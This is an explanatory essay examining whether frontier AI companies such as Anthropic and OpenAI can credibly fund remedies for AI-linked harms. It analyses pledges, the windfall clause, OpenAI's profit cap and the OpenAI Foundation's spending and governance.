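# Can frontier AI companies credibly fund remedies for the harms they cause?

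## What a self-funded remedy is and how to judge one

A self-funded remedy is money or a service that a company provides to prevent, repair or compensate for harm linked to its own products. The company may provide it voluntarily or under a settlement. Tobacco, opioid and mining companies have paid for remedies, mostly after the damage was done. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI systems, are predicting harm from their products and offering money in advance.

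On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to disrupt jobs much more than earlier technologies did, and perhaps for longer, as Huamani (2026) reported in June in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*. That $200 million pledge is one of several offers. In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). In March, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, promised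 to grant $1 billion within a year, partly to soften AI's effects on jobs and mental health, according to Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*.

### Why a company would pay before anyone makes it

The most obvious reason for a company to fund a remedy itself is speed. A court can't award anything until someone has been injured, found a defendant and proved a case, and a legislature needs a majority to act. A company only needs its board to decide. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its share fund: "given the pace of AI progress, bolder approaches may be needed".

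AI companies also have information that outsiders lack, because they can see which tasks customers hand to their models well before a lost job appears in official statistics. In an interview reported in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, argued that nobody can understand the disruption without studying it and publishing the results.

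Lawmakers have asked little of the industry. In September 2026, President Trump and technology executives signed a nonbinding safety pledge (*'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*, Common Dreams, 2026). Strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, is gaining support as a proposal, but *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) notes that it might not work and could curtail open-source AI. A worker whose employer replaces her with software generally has nobody to sue, so a voluntary payment may be the only one available. Dario Amodei does not appear to think voluntary payments will be enough. In the June essay that Huamani described, he suggested that governments could finance a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax.

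Companies may also fund remedies to improve their reputations. Anthropic announced its share fund eight days before it published its prospectus, and Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, placed the announcement in the context of increasingly negative public reactions to AI. A selfish motive does not make the money less useful to a laid-off translator who has to pay rent. But a company that gives to be liked has less reason to keep giving once public attention moves elsewhere.

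### Who can force payment

Companies use words like "commit", "invest" and "dedicate" to announce very different legal arrangements. The useful way to sort them is by who could make the company pay if it changed its mind.

| Arrangement | Who can force payment | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Nobody outside the company | Delay it, shrink it or drop it |
| Grant programme | Grantees, for the grants already signed | Stop after the current round |
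| Company-controlled fund | The company's own board | Redirect the money or wind up the fund |
| Independent trust | Trustees, and a court if the trustees fail | Only what the trust's founding document allows |
| Court-supervised settlement | Claimants or governments, through the judge | Appeal, renegotiate or go bankrupt |

The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment of October 2025 belongs in the top row despite its size. As Beaty noted, it came without a time frame, so no one can say when it has been broken. Anthropic's fund belongs further down because the company plans to place shares in a separate limited liability company, though Anthropic wholly owns that company and so keeps control. The OpenAI Foundation itself is harder to place. It is a charity, and regulators helped settle its present form, but its board also governs the business whose harms it might repair.

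The rows also differ in whether recipients have a right to payment. A claimant is a harmed person who has that right, while a grantee is someone the fund may choose to help. Normally only a trust or a settlement creates claimants, and only if its terms say so. A worker who loses her job to an AI system may receive help from a retraining charity without having a right to it.

### Four kinds of harm

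Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's IPO filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They cover dangers to investors because securities law requires companies to list those. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else and proposed a second prospectus for the public. That document would have to separate at least four harms, because they differ in victims and scale.

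Job loss affects very large numbers of people, most of whom could never prove which company's model was responsible. The loss per person is moderate and may last for years. Injury to users, such as the mental health crises that some lawsuits blame on chatbots, affects fewer people, who can usually name the product and sue its maker. Third parties can also be harmed without having agreed to any terms of service, such as a hospital whose records a criminal steals with an AI tool. These victims can often prove the loss but struggle to show that the developer, rather than the criminal, should pay. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a pandemic or worse. Its victims might include most of the public, and the courts and banks needed to compensate them might not be working.

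A remedy that suits one harmed party can be useless to another. For example, retraining grants don't help a hospital, and a laid-off worker gets no benefit from a litigation reserve.

### Four tests

The same four tests apply to every fund and promise, whether its author is an AI company or a cigarette maker.

Commitment depends on whether the company can take the money back. Independence is the degree to which people whom the company did not choose, does not pay and cannot remove decide how to spend it. Bella DeVaan, who directs the Charity Reform Initiative at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, argued for independence to Gamboa: "The fox can't guard the henhouse." DeVaan thinks the public, not the companies, should determine what the companies owe. Stated missions are weak evidence of commitment or independence. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private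 Gain?*, pointed out that the leading AI companies all profess to benefit humanity, and examined their corporate structures and the ways to hold them to that claim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, which is a much weaker duty than having to pay.

Adequacy is whether a fund can pay out enough money, soon enough, to match the size of the harm. Capture is the use of remedy money to influence those who study, judge or regulate the company. It differs from a lack of independence, which concerns who approves the payments rather than how they affect the recipients. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political giving with the shares in its fund, but a university department or newsroom that depends on a company's grants may still become less critical of it without being asked to.

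A fund can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a company could permanently give away shares but let its chief executive pick every trustee, or it could appoint an independent board but give it too little funding to matter.

### What makes a promise credible

The theory behind the commitment test comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), whose central idea is that a person can gain from a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. Saying "I will not pay more" achieves nothing, because the seller knows the buyer would. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000, paying $17,000 would cost $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to the buyer. The seller can then see that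 the buyer will refuse to pay more than $16,000.

A company that wants people to believe in a remedy has to make breaking its promise impossible, or worse for itself than keeping it. In lecture notes on strategic moves, Slantchev (2014) describes two of the main methods, reducing one's own freedom of action and manipulating future payoffs. A company could reduce its freedom of action by permanently handing shares to trustees, and change its future payoffs by signing a contract with a heavy penalty for default.

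Schelling also saw how such devices fail. The seller of the house can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The commitment holds only if the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to deal, and bets with many people are harder to undo than a bet with one. So it matters a good deal to whom a company owes its remedy. A company can quickly get one friendly foundation to agree to defer a payment, but not 40,000 claimants with separate rights.

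A company can also stake its reputation on a promise, but Schelling observed that this works only if outsiders can see both the original offer and the final outcome. If an AI company announces a sum and never publishes its spending, outsiders can see the offer but not the outcome.

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that credible commitments between trading partners appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments, and that partners can support an exchange by giving "hostages". A hostage is something the promiser values and loses if they break the promise. Ideally it is worth little to the holder, who then isn't tempted to seize it unfairly. The AI equivalent would be a bond, such as $10 billion that a company deposits with a public body and forfeits if its model causes a defined kind of accident.

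Game theorists object that after a broken promise, the holder will claim the hostage only if doing so is in the holder's interest, and the promiser can work this out beforehand. A government that relies on an AI company for tax revenue and military software might well choose not to claim the bond. Money also differs from Williamson's ideal hostage because everybody wants it, so a holder short of funds might invent a breach. Both problems are reasons to use a neutral judge with a written definition of the accident, which brings the arrangement close to the trust or the settlement in the table above.

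### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a perfectly binding promise is worth no more than the assets behind it. Lawyers call a party who cannot pay a judgment in full "judgment proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models how this affects the care people take to avoid accidents. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because they would lose $30,000 either way. In the model, the socially optimal level of care x minimises x + p(x)ℓ, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and ℓ is the loss. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral injurer with assets y smaller than ℓ minimises x + p(x)y instead, so the smaller y is, the less care the injurer takes.

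Suppose an AI company in this model has $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion accident. A safety programme costing $2 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.2%. The programme would lower society's expected loss by 0.8% of $500 billion, or $4 billion, so it is worth buying. But it would lower the company's expected loss by only 0.8% of $50 billion, or $0.4 billion, so the company does not buy it. Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, because a careful company then escapes liability altogether. Here, that raises the company's saving only to $0.5 billion, still far less than the programme's $2 billion cost.

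An irrevocable gift does not fix these incentives and can make them slightly worse. If the company gives $10 billion to a trust for future victims, it has $40 billion left to lose, and the programme now saves it only $0.32 billion. The trust helps victims only if the company would otherwise have spent the money or borrowed against it. If not, they would collect $50 billion in total with or without the trust. A bond that the company gets back after a year without accidents gives victims the same protection and keeps the full $50 billion at stake.

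Compulsory liability insurance is one standard answer, because a company that must buy full cover pays a premium for the whole expected loss. Few companies would buy full cover voluntarily, because part of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. For someone with $30,000 in assets, that part is 70% of the premium on a $100,000 policy. Shavell showed that compulsory cover works well when insurers can observe how careful the customer is, and can backfire when they cannot. The insurers must also be big enough, and Anthropic doubted in its prospectus that they are. Another answer is to let only companies with a minimum level of assets operate, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such a rule may undesirably shut out parties with little money. In AI it would favour the largest developers.

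### The adequacy ratio and wrong-way risk

A simple ratio makes adequacy easier to discuss:

adequacy ratio = money payable in the period of harm ÷ estimated loss in that period

A fund can be judged by the ratio of what it can pay in a year to that year's losses, which may be much lower than its announced value suggests. A fund with $50 billion in shares and a payout rate of 5% (the share of its assets spent on its purpose each year) can pay $2.5 billion a year. If 500,000 workers each lose $30,000 of income in a year, the loss is $15 billion and the ratio is about 0.17, although the fund's announced value is more than three times the loss. Covering the full loss would take 30% of the fund's assets, and doing so every year would empty it in a little over three years. The size of the loss is usually a guess, so the ratio is better given as a range, and for a catastrophe it is close to zero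 for any private fund.

The top line can also shrink because of the same event that makes the fund necessary, a danger called wrong-way risk. Suppose the $50 billion fund can spend everything at once and faces an accident costing $40 billion. The day before the accident, its ratio is 1.25. If the accident is the company's own fault and its shares fall by 80%, the fund holds $10 billion and the ratio is 0.25. If the company goes bankrupt, the shares may be worth nothing, because shareholders are paid only after all creditors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reported that Anthropic told investors a severe incident could bring liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust. According to Ortutay, Anthropic also listed an incident involving any frontier AI as a danger, even one that its own models did not cause.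 Swapping its shares for a rival's would therefore protect a fund less than it seems to.

For job losses, a fund's shares in the company can instead gain value as the need for money grows. If employers replace staff with the company's models, they pay the company and its share price rises. Shares are then a better reserve than cash. But a fund that holds only one company's shares does badly if a competitor's models displace the workers. Competition might also push the price of AI so low that millions lose work while no developer earns much, leaving the shares worth little when workers need them. A fund meant for both harms would do better to hold shares for job losses and, for accidents, cash or government bonds that the company cannot access.

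## The windfall clause and OpenAI's abandoned profit cap

Under a windfall clause, an AI company signs a contract to donate a rising share of its profits if they ever exceed a set fraction of the world's economic output. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came up with the idea, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a detailed proposal. It was meant to support people who lose their work through no fault of their own and to give labs a way to prove they are sincere about benefiting humanity. OpenAI helped fund the research, and the lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, listed an OpenAI email address.

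### What a signatory would owe

The amount depends on the company's yearly profit before income tax, measured against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these brackets as an illustration and did not claim that they were the best ones:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket that the company donates |
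|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Like income tax bands, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so earning more never leaves a company poorer. When the report came out, Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above the first threshold. Apple, the most profitable technology company, made a profit equal to about 0.06% of world output in 2018. The researchers found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket.

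If world output is about $120 trillion a year, the brackets begin at $120 billion, $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion of profit. A lab with $50 billion of yearly revenue would owe nothing even if it had no costs, because its profit would be only 0.04% of world output.

A company with $500 billion of profit would pay nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% on the remaining $380 billion, for a total of $3.8 billion, or 0.76% of its profit. According to the report, a typical Fortune 500 company already gives away about 1%. Shared equally among eight billion people, the $3.8 billion would be less than 50 cents each. The obligation becomes heavy only above $1.2 trillion. At $2.4 trillion of profit, the company would owe about $251 billion, roughly a tenth of its profit.

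So the clause can pay nothing while the harm is happening. If the lab with $50 billion of revenue had displaced all the workers in the earlier example, who lost $15 billion in a year, the adequacy ratio would be zero. For the company with $500 billion of profit, it would be about 0.25. Competition makes this worse, since five labs earning $110 billion each would owe nothing, while a single lab earning the same $550 billion would owe $4.3 billion. Employers would also keep much of the money they save on wages, and no single employer is likely to earn 0.1% of world output. A company that has just caused a catastrophe is also unlikely to report record profits.

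O'Keefe and colleagues accept most of this. They designed the clause for an unlikely future in which one or a few companies capture an enormous share of the economy, and they recommend other measures for less extreme outcomes. Lowering the thresholds would make the clause apply more widely, but it would also weaken their legal argument, which depends on the clause being cheap for the company that signs it.

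### Whether a court would uphold it

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to act in the company's interest. Delaware courts give directors wide latitude to make "reasonable" donations, using the federal tax deduction limit of 10% of a company's taxable income as a guide. A windfall payment could easily exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been unreasonable pay in 2005 if the company had known they would be worth that much.

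The example in the windfall clause proposal is a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, the payments have an expected present cost of $649 million when the company signs. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave that year, so a board could plausibly defend it as the price of better relations with staff, customers and governments.

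The clause binds the company to a "distributor", the body that will receive and spend the money. If the distributor takes on duties in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's generosity, the clause is an ordinary contract. Even without such duties, American courts often enforce promises to charities, although California and New York require that someone has acted on the promise first. A shareholder who objects would normally have three years from the signing to sue, because Delaware courts do not treat each payment under an old contract as a new wrong. After that, a judge would be reluctant to take away an innocent distributor's rights.

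This careful argument gets weaker as AI companies get stronger. With a 20% chance of a windfall and payments starting in ten years, the same formula gives a cost at signing of about $340 billion. A board would have a much harder time calling a gift of that size reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive, since a company with a clear prospect of a windfall has less reason to sign.

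### Investors, evasion and renegotiation

Investors might prefer a rival that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could pay in non-voting shares instead of cash, and could sell new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim on the windfall. Paying in shares changes little, because a company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by issuing $1 billion of shares. Exempting new investors does protect them, but a start-up that signs early and then raises round after round of exempt capital could shrink the part of its profits that the clause covers to almost nothing. The researchers concede that a clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

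Their answers on evasion are better. A company cannot hide profits in a subsidiary if the clause counts the whole group's profits. It cannot lawfully pay everything out as dividends first, because it can only pay dividends from what is left after its debts. Selling the valuable AI system to an outsider doesn't avoid the clause either, since the sale price counts as profit. Reinvestment is harder to address, because a lab in a close race will spend its surplus on research and computing anyway, and so report little profit without intending to cheat. The researchers left the accounting rules for reinvestment to later work.

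They also worry that a company rich enough to trigger the clause could outspend its opponents in court or bribe officials. They propose defences that include choosing courts in stable countries, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation.

A company might not need to cheat if it could persuade the distributor to accept less. This is Schelling's problem of the friendly third party, and whether the company could succeed depends on who the distributor is. O'Keefe and colleagues describe three possible distributors. One is a panel of experts that funds the most effective welfare projects, with an outside party possibly holding a contractual right to sue the managers. Another is a group of specialist teams that apply AI to goals such as health. The third, a Windfall Trust, would make every living person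 an equal beneficiary, able to hold the trustees to account. Having billions of beneficiaries would make the trust the hardest of the three to persuade to accept less, but also the hardest to set up.

### Would rivals sign, and would they stay?

A windfall clause that binds only one lab could help a less generous lab win the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) therefore models a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs. It adapts an existing model of an AI race in which each firm has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

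Firms race harder when they have more "enmity", which measures how much a firm minds losing. At an enmity of 0.5, a firm considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. If the firms know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and so accepts a 60% chance of disaster.

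Now suppose the winner must donate a share τ of the prize. Let d measure how much the firms dislike the donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). If d is 0.4 and the firms pledge 71% of the prize, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the leader becomes fully safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.71, because removing the risk of disaster outweighs its loss from donating part of the prize.

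Firms in the model often want to join. In the paper's main example, two firms that do not yet know who is ahead both gain from pledging the entire prize, provided d is no higher than about 0.4. With more competitors or greater enmity, firms will usually accept donations they dislike even more, because there is more danger to remove.

A leading company seldom gains by leaving a windfall clause. A leader so far ahead that it would have been fully safe anyway is worse off with the clause, but most others would only want to weaken it. In the worked example, a leader that had pledged everything would expect a payoff of 0.6, compared with 0.71 under the 71% pledge and 0.4 with no clause, so it has a reason to renegotiate but not to leave. Bova and colleagues conclude from this that an early clause is a credible commitment.

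That conclusion holds while the race is going on. Once a firm has won and avoided disaster, donating no longer improves its safety. Keeping everything is worth 1 to the firm and honouring the 71% pledge is worth 0.71, so only a court or its reputation would make it pay. The pledges in the model are also much larger than those in the original proposal. Under O'Keefe's brackets, a firm earning 2% of world output would donate about a tenth of its profit, and in the worked example a pledge of one tenth raises the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.43.

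### Who would spend the money

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner and the losers feel the same about the donations. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 online essay, explains why they might not. If the winning company's managers choose the good causes, the clause moves a huge amount of money from a broad group of shareholders to a few executives. A commenter on the essay gives the example of a chief executive who owns 10% of a company and so has 10% of the profits to spend on anything. If the company must give away half its profits, the executive has 5% to spend freely and may also direct the donated 50%, some of it towards political causes, an arrangement many rich people would prefer.

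Rivals would then have more reason to race, because a winning competitor would spend a fortune on causes they oppose. The objection also undermines the model. If the winner values the donations as much as its own money, and the losers dislike them as much as if the winner had kept the cash, the clause drops out of the equations and the firms race exactly as before.

Another commenter replied that all three designs in the original report pay into bodies the company does not control. The essay's author accepted this but was criticising what companies would probably do in practice, where managers would have great freedom in setting up the trust. The author thought board oversight would not help much because many technology companies have weak boards. I find the essay's own remedy of naming the beneficiaries in the contract more convincing, because nobody could then choose them later.

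In 2023 the author knew of no signatory that had set up a legally binding trust, and no frontier lab appears to have signed a windfall clause since.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI came closest to adopting a windfall clause. In March 2019 it moved most of its staff into a new for-profit arm because it needed billions of dollars for computing and talent, more than a charity could raise. OpenAI (2019) promised that investors and employees could earn only up to a cap and that the original nonprofit would own everything above it. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's 100% share above the cap was far more than the 20% or 50% in O'Keefe's brackets. The cap depended on each investor's return rather than on world output.

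OpenAI negotiated its profit cap with each investor, expected later rounds to accept lower multiples, and warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects statements and press reports, chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in the single digits. In 2023, news outlets reported that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, the cap would double in less than four years.

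Very few people could have enforced the promise. The nonprofit owned the excess returns, and only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors. Outside the company, the main check was the state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). No individual beneficiary had a claim to any of the money. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued to stop the restructuring, and the newsletter Obsolete reported that the judge indicated she could block it if he had standing to sue.

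In May 2025, Altman told employees in a letter published by OpenAI (2025) that the company would drop the cap and give everyone ordinary stock. He wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not with many strong competitors. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people at most tasks.) He also expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps trillions.

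The argument about competitors is weak. If rivals keep OpenAI's profits modest, the cap never takes effect and costs investors nothing. Obsolete concluded that investors must have begun to see a real chance of reaching the cap. The argument about capital is stronger. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's unusual structure. However, *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* notes that Bloomberg had reported more demand for the October 2024 funding round than OpenAI could accept. The economist Luigi Zingales objected that a limit of 100 times the original investment does not really constrain fundraising. His objection is a good one for the first investors, but weaker for later ones if their limits were in single digits.

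The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose it. Delaware's conditions cover the nonprofit's control of the company, safety decisions and advance notice of major governance changes, but none preserves the cap. The nonprofit instead received a 26% stake in ordinary shares and a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares later if the price rises enough.

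The nonprofit agreed to give up the cap in what OpenAI's lawyers described as an exchange of its economic interests for equity. Its board approved the terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. But the board also governed the business that wanted to remove the cap, and Altman, the chief executive of that business, sat on it. The nonprofit was in the position of the third party in Schelling's house sale, except that it already controlled the company, which was in the position of the buyer.

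The exchange helped the public in middling outcomes, where ordinary shares are worth a great deal and no investor would have reached a cap, but hurt it in the extreme outcomes the cap was meant for. Obsolete considered a scenario, based on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that, or under $0.31 trillion. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts Microsoft's stake after the restructuring at roughly 27%, which would be worth more than $8 trillion if later share sales did not dilute it.

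### Windfall promises after the cap

The windfall idea has survived in other forms. OpenAI's warrant, Anthropic's October 2026 plan to tie increases in its fund's shares to the company's value, and Dario Amodei's suggestion to tax AI companies would all send the public more money if AI pays off spectacularly. The warrant and the Anthropic plan depend on the company's value, which O'Keefe and colleagues had called an especially promising option. Managers cannot easily push a share price down without angering shareholders, and a fund can receive shares before the company has made any profit.

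A company's value still measures its success, not anyone's losses. The OpenAI nonprofit's warrant pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, so the nonprofit won't know what the warrant is worth until 2040, regardless of how many people lose their jobs before then.

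## The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI's nonprofit gave up the profit cap, it became one of the richest charities in the world and kept control of the company its wealth depends on. OpenAI presents this arrangement as the public's main protection, but critics think it is the main problem.

### What the nonprofit received

On October 28, 2025, the charity that OpenAI's founders set up ten years earlier took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business beneath it became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received 26% of the company's ordinary shares, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant for further shares, but OpenAI did not disclose how many. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee,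 called on the company to publish the terms.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Class N gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors. The other shareholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

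OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have been much worse for the public. It would have left the nonprofit with no more power than any other minority shareholder, and a month later the press valued the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion. The Delaware Department of Justice, which hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, credits the attorneys general of Delaware and California with prompting OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control.

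### What California can enforce

The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the restructuring in a memorandum signed the day before the deal closed. Most of the memorandum's terms concern power rather than money. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can stop the company from releasing a model. The company must also give the Foundation staff, services and access to its models free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

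Other terms help the state oversee the company and the Foundation. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in its own Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a plan at the Foundation's expense.

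The memorandum is a commitment in Schelling's sense, because OpenAI cannot end it without the state's consent and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. But OpenAI owes that commitment to a single elected official, whose successors may be less interested in enforcing it. Schelling argued that a promise to many people is harder to undo, though no injured user or laid-off worker is a party to this agreement.

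The memorandum sets no minimum for the Foundation's spending and does not include the $25 billion commitment. Its closest term is a general duty to carry out the charitable purpose. If the Foundation gave away almost nothing for five years, California would have to rely on general charity law, because OpenAI would not have broken any specific spending term.

### Promises and payments

The $25 billion commitment came with the restructuring. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs both the Foundation and the company, said the money would go to curing diseases and to "technical solutions to AI resilience", meaning ways to limit the damage that AI can do. He did not say how much each area would get or when the money would be spent.

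Taylor was more specific in March 2026, writing in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience and community programmes. Part of this money counts towards the $25 billion. In August the Foundation called the $1 billion a "goal" and reported that it was "well on our way", without saying how much it had spent. Missing an expectation or a goal is less embarrassing than missing a commitment, and none of the three gives anyone a right to the money.

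In early December 2026, the press reported on the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation's interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant. The Foundation paid about $41 million in grants that year to more than 200 organisations. Beaty had reported $40.5 million in grants to community groups that December, which probably account for nearly all of the total. In 2018, when the nonprofit still ran the laboratory itself, it listed $51 million in expenses.

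| Spending | Amount in a year | Payout rate on $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants made in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |
| Promise for the year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | 0.6% |
| A 5% rule like that for private foundations | About $8.4 billion | 5% |

The Foundation would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion at $1 billion a year, but about three years if it spent 5% of its assets each year.

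The 2025 figure is a little unfair because the Foundation held its new shares for only the last nine weeks of the year. On a rough pro rata calculation, a private foundation in the same position would have owed about $1.5 billion for 2025, due by the end of 2026. The promised $1 billion is less than even this partial-year amount.

The Foundation's wealth has since grown faster than its giving. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that if all the money in that round bought new shares, the Foundation's stake would have fallen to 22.3% but would still have been worth about $190 billion. On that estimate, the shares gained about $50 billion in three months, 50 times what the Foundation promised to spend in a year.

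The Foundation has reasons to spend slowly. It hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026, and in August it was still looking for a head of grant operations. A charity that rushes to give away $8 billion without people to assess applications will waste a lot of it. Shares that the Foundation keeps may also be worth far more later. But OpenAI's own forecasts make waiting harder to defend. Not For Private Gain pointed out that Sam Altman expected the company to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If the disruption comes that early, help in 2035 will be too late for many of the people who need it.

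The promised $1 billion also looks small compared with the harm. In the earlier example, 500,000 workers lose $15 billion of income in a year. If the Foundation spent the whole $1 billion on them, the adequacy ratio would be 0.07. A 5% payout would raise it to about 0.56.

### Why the 5% rule does not apply

American tax law divides charities into private foundations and public charities. A private foundation usually gets its money from one family or company. Since 1969, Congress has required private foundations to pay out a minimum each year, now about 5% of their investment assets, so that donors cannot collect a tax benefit while the money sits unused. Public charities, such as hospitals and organisations with broad public support, have no minimum payout.

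Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so the rule does not apply to it, as Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* explains. OpenAI (2025) wrote in a letter to California's attorney general that its founders had believed a public charity would be the most effective vehicle for the mission. Some commentators thought the restructuring had turned the Foundation into a private foundation. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity, but raises concerns about some of the rules for both public charities and private foundations.

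Reclassifying the OpenAI Foundation as a private foundation would force it to spend, but it might also have to give up part of its stake and perhaps its control, because a private foundation and its insiders generally may not own more than 20% of a company's voting shares between them. A required minimum payout would be a simpler way to speed up spending while preserving nonprofit control. The Foundation's board could adopt one at any time, and California could have made one a condition of the deal.

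### Who decides how to spend it

The Foundation describes itself as a separate corporation that "operates independently". But when the restructuring closed, seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. In September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board only. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, therefore counted two of the Foundation's eleven directors who did not also sit on the company's board.

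Christiano's arrival satisfied the requirement for a second director with no seat on the company's board, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics accept this, but the memorandum's wording suggests that an existing director would leave the company's board. It refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), and OpenAI wrote that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone. Such a move would have reduced the number of directors serving on both boards. Because OpenAI brought in a newcomer instead, and had already added the two bankers, that number rose from seven to nine over the year.

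Christiano is still a serious choice. He is an AI safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He can ask awkward questions, put objections on record and talk to the attorneys general, but he and Kolter cannot outvote the other nine directors. Directors also choose their own successors, so those nine can decide who joins the board.

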